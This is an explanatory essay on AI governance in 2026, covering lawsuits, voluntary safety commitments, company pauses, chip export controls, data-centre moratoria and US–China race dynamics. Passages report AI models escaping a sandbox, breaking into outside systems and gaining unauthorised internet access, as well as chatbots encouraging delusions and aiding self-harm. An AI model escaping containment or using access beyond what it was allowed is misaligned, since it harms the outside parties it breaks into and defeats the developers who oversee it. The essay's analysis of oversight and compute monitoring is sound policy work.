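Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) in Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages. If these suits follow the pattern of those against Meta, the states may win money and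 more controls for young users.

Such controls cost a developer little and don't affect the training of more capable models. The lawsuits could still matter for catastrophic risk, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and those might show what a company knew about its models' dangers. Judges will also have to decide how far a developer is responsible for what its model does, and their rulings would apply to later cases about AI agents.

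The agents' break-ins of 2026 are an obvious subject for such a case. SAFE's liability rule would make suing easier for the companies whose systems the agents entered. Trahan published a separate draft in October to help people harmed by AI recover damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But most of the break-ins caused little visible damage, so ordinary compensation would cost a large developer almost nothing. The damages would be large enough to matter to the developer only if judges were willing to punish it for the harm its agents could have done, as Weil proposes.

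## Standards, voluntary commitments and company pledges

A judge deciding whether a developer was careless will probably ask what careful developers do, and most written descriptions of that are in documents that no legislature passed. A technical standard is a detailed specification for building, testing or managing something. A code of practice explains how to comply with a law. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, usually made by several companies to a government. A company safety framework is a developer's own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what precautions it needs.

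| | Who writes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Committees at a standards body, mostly industry engineers | The company may lose a certificate, and customers who insist on one |
| Code of practice | Experts or officials, after consulting companies | A regulator looks harder, and can fine the company if it broke the underlying law |
| Voluntary commitment | Governments and companies | Bad publicity |
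| Company safety framework | The company itself | Whatever the company decides, unless a law such as California's SB 53 makes it follow the framework |

### How a voluntary rule hardens

Legislators can make a voluntary rule binding by referring to it in a law, as California did with safety frameworks. A government can also write the rule into its contracts. Starting in 2017, the Pentagon required its suppliers to follow a federal cybersecurity standard. It found that many of them didn't, and in November 2025 it began phasing in certification.

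Insurers can do the same through the terms they offer. American fire insurers helped establish Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment, because they were paying for the fires. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an AI equivalent, a framework for safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. But insurers can only cover losses they can estimate and afford to pay, which excludes the catastrophes that campaigners fear most.

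Courts can give a voluntary practice legal force without anyone having planned it. In 1928 two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey because the tugs towing them had no working radios and missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they may still decide that a whole industry was careless. If most frontier developers test their models for hacking ability before release, a developer that skips the test will be easier to sue. Companies know that voluntary practices can gain legal force this way, which gives them a reason to promise less.

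A government rule that builds on voluntary commitments can also be revoked. In 2023 President Biden's officials obtained safety promises from 15 AI companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action", and that October's executive order built on them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

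### The biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA out of one organism and joining it to another's. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

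In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but as far as anyone knows, researchers observed it.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to replace the moratorium with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria, so that any that escaped would die. They still ruled out a few experiments. Some participants had resisted any rules until the lawyers present explained that an infected technician might sue them.

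In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. The NIH took funding away from Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without permission. Congress considered several bills that would have bound private companies too, but biologists lobbied against them and none passed.

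Local politicians were harder to satisfy. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, and some of its biologists objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held televised hearings, and in July 1976 the city council halted such work for three months, then extended the pause to about six. During the pause, a panel of residents with no expertise in the subject questioned scientists on both sides and recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made that the law in February 1977, so the guidelines applied to everyone doing such work in the city, whoever funded it. Biotechnology companies still moved to Cambridge, perhaps partly because the rules there were settled.

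The guidelines affected how and where people did research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory, because it had no access to a secure enough one in the United States. Its rivals, working with the new company Genentech, built the gene from chemicals instead of copying human DNA. The guidelines didn't cover synthetic genes, and the group working with Genentech was the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

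Meanwhile the danger came to look much smaller. The weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and when researchers put a mouse virus's DNA into *E. coli*, the result was far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it. The case is good evidence that researchers can stop voluntarily, but much weaker evidence that stopping prevents disasters, since there may have been none to prevent. The researchers' restraint also didn't keep the Soviet Union from secretly starting to use genetic engineering for weapons.

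### Would AI companies comply for the same reasons?

Researchers probably obeyed the guidelines mainly to keep their funding, though this can't explain the moratorium, which came before any threat to funding. AI companies depend on investors and customers instead. The nearest equivalent to the NIH is the government as a customer, but it has much less power over them. Anthropic, for example, still held a record share sale after losing the Pentagon's favour.

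Biologists also gave up little by waiting. The moratorium covered a small part of their work, lasted about seven months and applied to their rivals as well. Hardly anyone had a product to sell, whereas a frontier AI developer that stops training models gives up the main part of its business.

The field was small enough that everyone knew who was doing what, and a scientist who cheated would have had trouble publishing the result. AI has even fewer frontier developers, and their employees often know one another. But a company can profit from a model without publishing anything about it.

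Of the reasons biologists accepted the NIH guidelines, fear of legislation and lawsuits applies best to AI. Biologists wanted to avoid stricter rules, and AI companies now have similar worries. This fear can also lead to rules designed mainly to prevent legislation.

Evidence about the danger has also moved in opposite directions in biology and AI. Biologists could promise that rules would loosen as experiments showed the work to be safe, and the rules did loosen. The incidents of 2026 gave AI companies reasons to tighten their rules, so a developer that accepts a temporary limit can't count on it ending soon.

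### Europe's code of practice

Europe has gone furthest in connecting voluntary rules to law. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and took comments from about a thousand participants. Two chapters cover documentation and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the most powerful models. It lists four dangers that developers should assess in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

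Twenty-six companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it obeys the law. The Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and could take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same duties under the Act but must prove in some other way that it meets them, and can expect more questions.

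A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would offer more. Once the Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it, regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the parts of the law it covers.

The standards for the AI Act are late. The Commission wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft didn't go out for public comment until that October. The same month, the standards bodies adopted emergency procedures to finish the main ones by the end of 2026. The standards cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, which leaves the code as the main guide for frontier models. The delay also weakened the law. Companies complained that they couldn't prepare without knowing the standards, and the Commission cited the missing standards as a reason when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. When a legislature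 leaves the details to a standards committee, where industry has many of the seats, it gives that committee some control over when the law takes effect.

### Promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level. Four more companies later made the same promises.

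By the end of 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the signatories missing from the list. xAI had only a draft ready in time for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months but took six months to publish it.

Three of the 12 companies with published frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit could have prompted nine at most. Some of those nine companies might have written one anyway, because the EU was drafting its code of practice and California was debating SB 1047.

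The companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that June, and in August 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promise, which Google denied. The commitments were worded loosely enough for both sides to quote them, and nobody had been appointed to settle the dispute.

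### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

Since 2023 Anthropic's framework had committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. Under the new policy it would consider a delay if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular risk reports, some with outside review.

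Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company also cited the lack of government action and the difficulty of telling from tests when a model had become too dangerous. Competition therefore seems to have influenced the company more than outside pressure did, and most of the pressure from safety campaigners was for the opposite decision.

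A reasonable defence of the change is that Anthropic announced it before the promise came due, as a company should once it has decided not to keep a promise. But the original promise was valuable because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive. As stopping came to look more expensive, the company rewrote the promise without needing anyone outside to agree.

### OpenAI stops twice

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its AI training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason, early evidence that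 an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

The framework may have contributed to the pause, since it calls for safeguards at that level while a model is still in development. It is hard to tell how much it contributed, because the incident alone would have embarrassed any company into doing something. The pause covered only some training and was planned to last two weeks. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI was training a more powerful model, and by September 11 it had launched Astra.

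By then outside pressure had grown. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause at a staff meeting, one that rival companies would join. The article mentions resignations and former researchers' warnings as background. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it may have had less to lose by slowing down. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk also called for slower development. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that in theory the companies could have slowed down at any time.

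OpenAI again suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The suspension lasted until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's current safeguards, which include keeping live internet access out of frontier training. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, remained an aspiration.

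No law required either pause, and both followed an incident inside the company. Warnings alone had less effect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Outside criticism may have made the company more willing to pause the second time, but the simplest explanation for both pauses is that its models had escaped.

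The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks and probably had little effect on the pace of development. The changes to how OpenAI trains its models may last longer.

### Who may agree to slow down, and by what measure

A longer halt would need rivals to agree, and competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. AI companies have asked for an exemption, but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than that debate suggests. But shared testing methods are much easier to defend than an agreement on when to release a product, and a pause looks more like such an agreement.

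On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, which describes how well a model predicts text.

A model gives a probability to each possible next word. If it typically gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing blindly among 20 words. A better model might give the correct word 1 in 10, for a perplexity of 10. In general, for a text of *N* words in which the model gave the correct words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

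perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it tends to fall smoothly as developers train larger models on more text. Kaplan responded for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and offered to work together, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

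Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. But two rival companies now publish figures for the same quantity, which any agreed limit would require. Neither has accepted a limit yet. The proposal may have been influenced by the two pauses and by the draft SAFE bill in Congress, which would let a regulator impose limits of this kind. If the companies have a measure ready, the regulator may adopt it.

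### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a series of incidents that summer, but the text came from the industry. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a draft before the companies' lunch with Trump. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies didn't sign.

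Under the one-page Accord, companies are to build internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and block cyberattacks, put a dedicated team in charge of them, hire an outside auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the results. The Accord had no penalties and, at first, no dates. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The Accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, so it could become law, but it could equally give Congress a reason to wait. That same day Trump said he would never "stifle" the technology.

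On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on a set of deadlines (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreed dates do not include a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

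A company could meet the first deadline by renaming an existing team and signing a contract on December 31. Better evidence of compliance would be a published contract showing which models the auditor may examine, including those that only employees use, and whether it may publish its findings. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into outside systems "in unexpected ways", so an independent count of such break-ins should fall. The most convincing evidence would be a company delaying a model because an auditor objected, before anything had gone wrong. Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed the Accord, offer a rough comparison. If they hire auditors just as quickly, the Accord probably made little difference.

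Auditors, like testing firms, may go easy on a client. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, it had earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The Accord has no such board, and each AI company will choose its own auditor.

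## Limits on chips and data centres

An auditor depends on what a company is willing to show, but chips and data centres are harder to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a few factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and its owner needs land, a grid connection and usually several permits. Officials can therefore restrict chips and data centres with powers they already have, such as export licensing and zoning.

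Governments have limited chips and data centres mostly for reasons other than existential risk. The United States restricts chip exports to stay ahead of China, and towns reject data centres because of water use, noise and electricity bills. These limits might still slow dangerous development, but officials can lift them without considering whether AI has become safer.

### Chip exports to China

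In October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, or the equipment to make them, without a licence. It said China was using such chips to develop weapons and abuse human rights. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies.

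Most of the pressure for controls came from people worried about China's military. A government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. But people worried about AI risk also contributed. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks, gave $55 million in 2019 to start a research centre at Georgetown University, which published detailed studies of how to restrict China's chip supply. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, and one of its chip experts, Saif Khan, then worked in Biden's White House. This looks like a success for inside advocacy, although a government so anxious about China might have imposed the controls anyway.

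Nvidia opposed US export controls and designed chips that complied with them. It sold China slower versions of its chips until the Commerce Department banned those too in October 2023, then designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, but by August it had agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. That December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for a 25% share. The department began reviewing such sales case by case in January 2026. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying American chips.

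The controls seem to have left China short of computing power. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15%. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. Part of the gap would exist without the controls, because American companies have spent far more on data centres.

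Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in hardware would suggest. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers have used chips more efficiently, learned from American models' outputs and rented computing power abroad.

Chinese companies have also bought smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people know so little about where chips go after a sale.

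China's own chipmakers have grown but remain far behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% in 2027. McGuire worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, so he has some stake in the export controls' success. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a larger stake in their removal, says they failed because they encouraged Chinese competitors. China had been subsidising chipmakers for years before the controls began in 2022, so they probably sped up an existing effort.

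For most of this period, Nvidia could sell every advanced chip it made. A chip it couldn't send to China usually went to another customer, often an American one. The export controls therefore affected who builds advanced AI more than how soon somebody builds it. They reduce existential risk only if American developers use their lead to be more careful, and in 2026 those developers were still racing one another.

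### The revolt against data centres

In principle, local opponents of data centres can reduce the total supply of computing power. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to pause new data centres. Its order withholds state environmental permits for up to a year from sites drawing 50 megawatts or more, but exempts applications that officials had already deemed complete (SiliconANGLE, *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). By August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026).

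Texas matters more than New York because about a quarter of America's planned AI construction is there, according to Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. In September, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who once promoted the state as the "epicenter of AI development", ordered a halt to environmental permits for data centres. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reported that campaigners had counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks. At least six were new permits to begin clearing and digging. The state agency suspended those after the campaigners complained, according to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, so the campaigners' checks on the records made the order more effective.

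*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Twenty of the contests produced bans, partial bans or six-month moratoria, and in four, voters refused to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the results had no legal force. More than half of the contests were in Ohio, where several towns banned only sites using more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

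Estimates of how much the opposition has stopped vary widely. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported that companies had cancelled at least $260 billion of investment after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September. About half of the projects that met such opposition during the year were cancelled. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) gives a lower count from a rival tracker, Relae, which recorded 16 projects stopped in that quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the quarter's losses at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for the same period. Both trackers' records are incomplete because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost.

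SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, checked individual projects and found that moratoria had a much smaller effect. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, developers had planned about 21 gigawatts of capacity in the areas with moratoria, but only 2.3 gigawatts were likely to face delay, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Most of the moratoria covered the wrong site or permit, or would expire before they had any effect.

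These findings are compatible. The audit left out the Texas pause and projects that companies withdrew without a moratorium, while the dollar totals include early proposals that might never have been built. Developers often propose several sites when they need only one. Campaigners also didn't cause every delay. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traced the popular claim in its title to an article about shortages of electrical equipment.

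The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned American expansion, as Hashim reported. The effect could be a delay of a few months. Three weeks later the bank still expected strong growth through 2028, with another 52 gigawatts possible in that year alone, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). The bank added that new policies might slow this growth.

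Little of the 45% had materialised by early December. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that several cities acted after the vote, including Edmond, Oklahoma, which extended its pause until the end of June 2027. The largest decision will be in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium. Foxhall (2026) reports in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that she wants the moratorium to last until the legislature, which meets in January, passes protections for residents. Her demands include union labour and an end to secrecy agreements, and developers could meet both without limiting what they train.

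The industry has noticed that it can satisfy many of its opponents. Owens (2026), in *Data center development in flux after midterm election results*, cites an expert who expects rules on water use and utility costs to ease local concerns and help projects go ahead. A national moratorium would be harder for the industry to overcome with concessions. However, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* reports that a bill for one has gained little support in Congress, partly because members fear losing ground to China.

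### Would fewer data centres mean less risk?

Campaigners who want to slow AI have an obvious interest in these local fights. Their argument goes like this.

1. Developers need more computing power each year to keep making models more capable at the present pace.
2. That computing power has to come from new data centres.
3. When a community blocks a data centre, developers end up with less computing power than they would have had.
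4. With less computing power, frontier models improve more slowly.
5. Slower improvement lowers the risk, because researchers and governments get more time to prepare.

The third premise fails if the developer builds elsewhere. Newton expects companies to move their data centres to other states, other countries or even into space. Training is easy to move because it doesn't have to happen near a model's users. OpenAI and its partners announced a large site in Abu Dhabi in 2025, before most of the moratoria. But moving takes time, since the new site needs its own power supply, and American chips for a site abroad may need an export licence. A single town's ban probably delays a developer by a few months. Simultaneous pauses in Texas, Georgia and Virginia would cause much longer delays, because few other places have as much power and construction under way.

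Better algorithms weaken the fourth premise. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and that each doubling of computing power and efficiency combined brings the same gain in capability. If limits on data centres cut hardware growth from fourfold to twofold, the new pace as a share of the old is

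(ln 2 + ln *a*) / (ln 4 + ln *a*),

where *a* is the yearly gain in efficiency. This comes to 72% if *a* is 3 and 87% if *a* is 60. Even if the hardware stopped growing altogether, progress would continue at 44% to 75% of its old pace. The true slowdown would be larger, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms.

Companies can also protect their most important work from a chip shortage by cutting back elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing budget on research, and only a minority of that research spending went to the final training of released models. If the largest training run uses a fifth of a company's chips, the company could lose another fifth without delaying that run, by running fewer experiments or turning away new customers, as OpenAI did in 2026. No company could turn away customers indefinitely, because their payments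 help fund training.

The fifth premise depends on who runs short of chips. A company might limit its safety researchers' access first, and universities and small laboratories would find chips harder to afford. A delay caused by a county's worries about groundwater also won't necessarily come when extra time would be most useful.

Scattered bans slow frontier training very little, but a year-long halt across several large states could delay it by months. Such a halt would probably do more than OpenAI's brief pauses in 2026, even though most of its supporters would want it for other reasons.

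### Why America stopped ordering reactors

Half a century ago, opponents of nuclear power campaigned locally against large, expensive buildings, and most new construction stopped. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, two in 1978, and then none for about three decades. They also cancelled more than 100 reactors they had already ordered.

Economic conditions explain the timing of this decline better than the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which happened in March 1979, after the decline had begun. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, and utilities had ordered reactors expecting this to continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell by more than half, and high interest rates made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that took a decade to build.

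Safety rules added to construction costs, especially after the accident, when regulators required changes to half-built plants. But in 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The rules required some of that supervision, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise they caused.

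Opponents of nuclear power had their clearest success at Shoreham, on Long Island. The utility finished the plant for about $6 billion, but in 1983 Suffolk County decided that residents could not escape an accident in time and refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The state's governor backed the county, and the plant never opened commercially. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 protesters in 1977, one of the two planned reactors opened 13 years later. Giugni found that antinuclear protest alone had no detectable effect on policy nationally.

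Weak demand and high costs were probably the main reasons utilities stopped ordering reactors, and stricter rules made it harder for the industry to recover. Opposition stopped a few plants directly and contributed to the stricter rules, for example through a 1971 lawsuit that forced regulators to review each reactor's environmental effects. Without the campaigners, utilities would probably have finished some more reactors but still cancelled many others.

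Delay was ruinous for utilities building nuclear plants because they were paying interest on plants that fewer customers needed. AI companies in 2026 have more demand than they can serve, so they can wait, pay a town more or build elsewhere. Local opposition could stop much more construction if investors lost confidence in AI. Even then, existing data centres would probably keep running, as about 100 American reactors did.

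### How governments could lose track of compute

If a government someday wanted to restrain AI for safety, it would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, asks whether that will still be possible. He assumes a system like the one in MIRI's model treaty, which limits training and research. To enforce those limits, governments would gather chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip.

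This is feasible now because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett describes several ways in which it could become impossible:

- Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread so many chips that nobody could find enough of them.
- Developers could learn to train one model across many small sites, each below the limit.
- More efficient algorithms could let a small, unmonitored cluster train a dangerous model.
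- A company could train a dangerous model before the controls exist. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model, and its files take up only about a terabyte. No government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett thinks it is difficult to reverse the spread of chips, and almost impossible to undo better algorithms or the existence of a dangerous model. He recommends building chips that report their location, renting computing power to small users instead of selling them chips, and keeping chip production concentrated. He thinks governments should start early because nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return beforehand.

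His estimates of efficiency gains leave the deadline very uncertain. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times as much computing power as anyone could assemble unnoticed. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, an unmonitored cluster could train the model in about four years. If it falls by a factor of 60, the cluster could do so in less than 14 months. Governments could extend either period by restricting research, but those restrictions would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

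Barnett also assumes that a given capability stays equally dangerous over time. A model that could break into most computer systems in 2026 may be much less of a threat in 2030, if better models have found and fixed the flaws by then. This objection is weaker for biological weapons, because people can't fix weaknesses in their immune systems the way they can fix software.

His recommendations also have more drawbacks than he suggests. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown features, which the company denied. Chips that report their location would give foreign buyers another reason to prefer Huawei's. The supply chain would then become less concentrated, though controls on chipmaking equipment can slow this.

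Local limits on data centres could make monitoring harder too. A site just below the 25-megawatt threshold that several Ohio towns adopted could hold roughly 12,000 chips, if each uses about two kilowatts including cooling. That number is within Barnett's range for training a frontier model. If developers responded by building many small sites, inspectors would have more places to find and watch.

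## Restraint between rival states

A government can send inspectors into its own country's data centres but not into a rival's. Opponents of national limits on AI think this is a decisive argument against such limits, because a country that limits its own AI development can't make others do the same.

### The race argument

Applied to the United States and China, the objection has five steps.

1. If the United States limits frontier AI, China will continue.
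2. The country with the best AI will gain a military advantage over the other.
3. Neither country can check whether the other has stopped.
4. So an agreement to stop together would not hold.
5. So American limits would shift the danger to China without lowering it, and leave the United States weaker.

If the United States restrained its AI development, China would probably continue its own, at least at first. But it would move more slowly because its developers learn from American models, as Lifland and colleagues argued. China's leaders may also be racing partly because the United States is, in which case American restraint could make them less inclined to race.

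A lead in AI would help a country hack its rivals and choose targets in a war, but it is less clear that a lead in superintelligence would make anyone safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written by two MIRI researchers, considers what would happen if the American government raced to dominate the technology. The government would have to stay ahead, avoid a war with countries that foresaw its dominance, keep control of its own systems, and prevent anyone from using them to seize power at home. The paper rates the risks of war and of losing control as high. MIRI wants a halt, so its staff could be expected to rate a race badly, but a government trying to win would still face these problems.

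Some research supports the race argument. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One modelled technology races and found them especially dangerous when competitors were closely matched. If American limits only let China catch up, both countries might take more risks.

Even if China continued and nobody could check on it, the danger might still fall if the other country stopped. If each country's programme had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%, with both running and 10% with only one. The benefit would disappear if the remaining country's risk rose to 19%, for example because it had lost access to the other's safety research.

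### When both countries would keep a promise to stop

Whether an agreement could hold depends on what each government wants most. In the table below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

| This country | Its rival | Score if it most wants to win alone (prisoner's dilemma) | Score if it most wants both to stop (assurance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Stops | 4 | 3 |
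| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Stops | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both countries race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both stopped. A promise to stop doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

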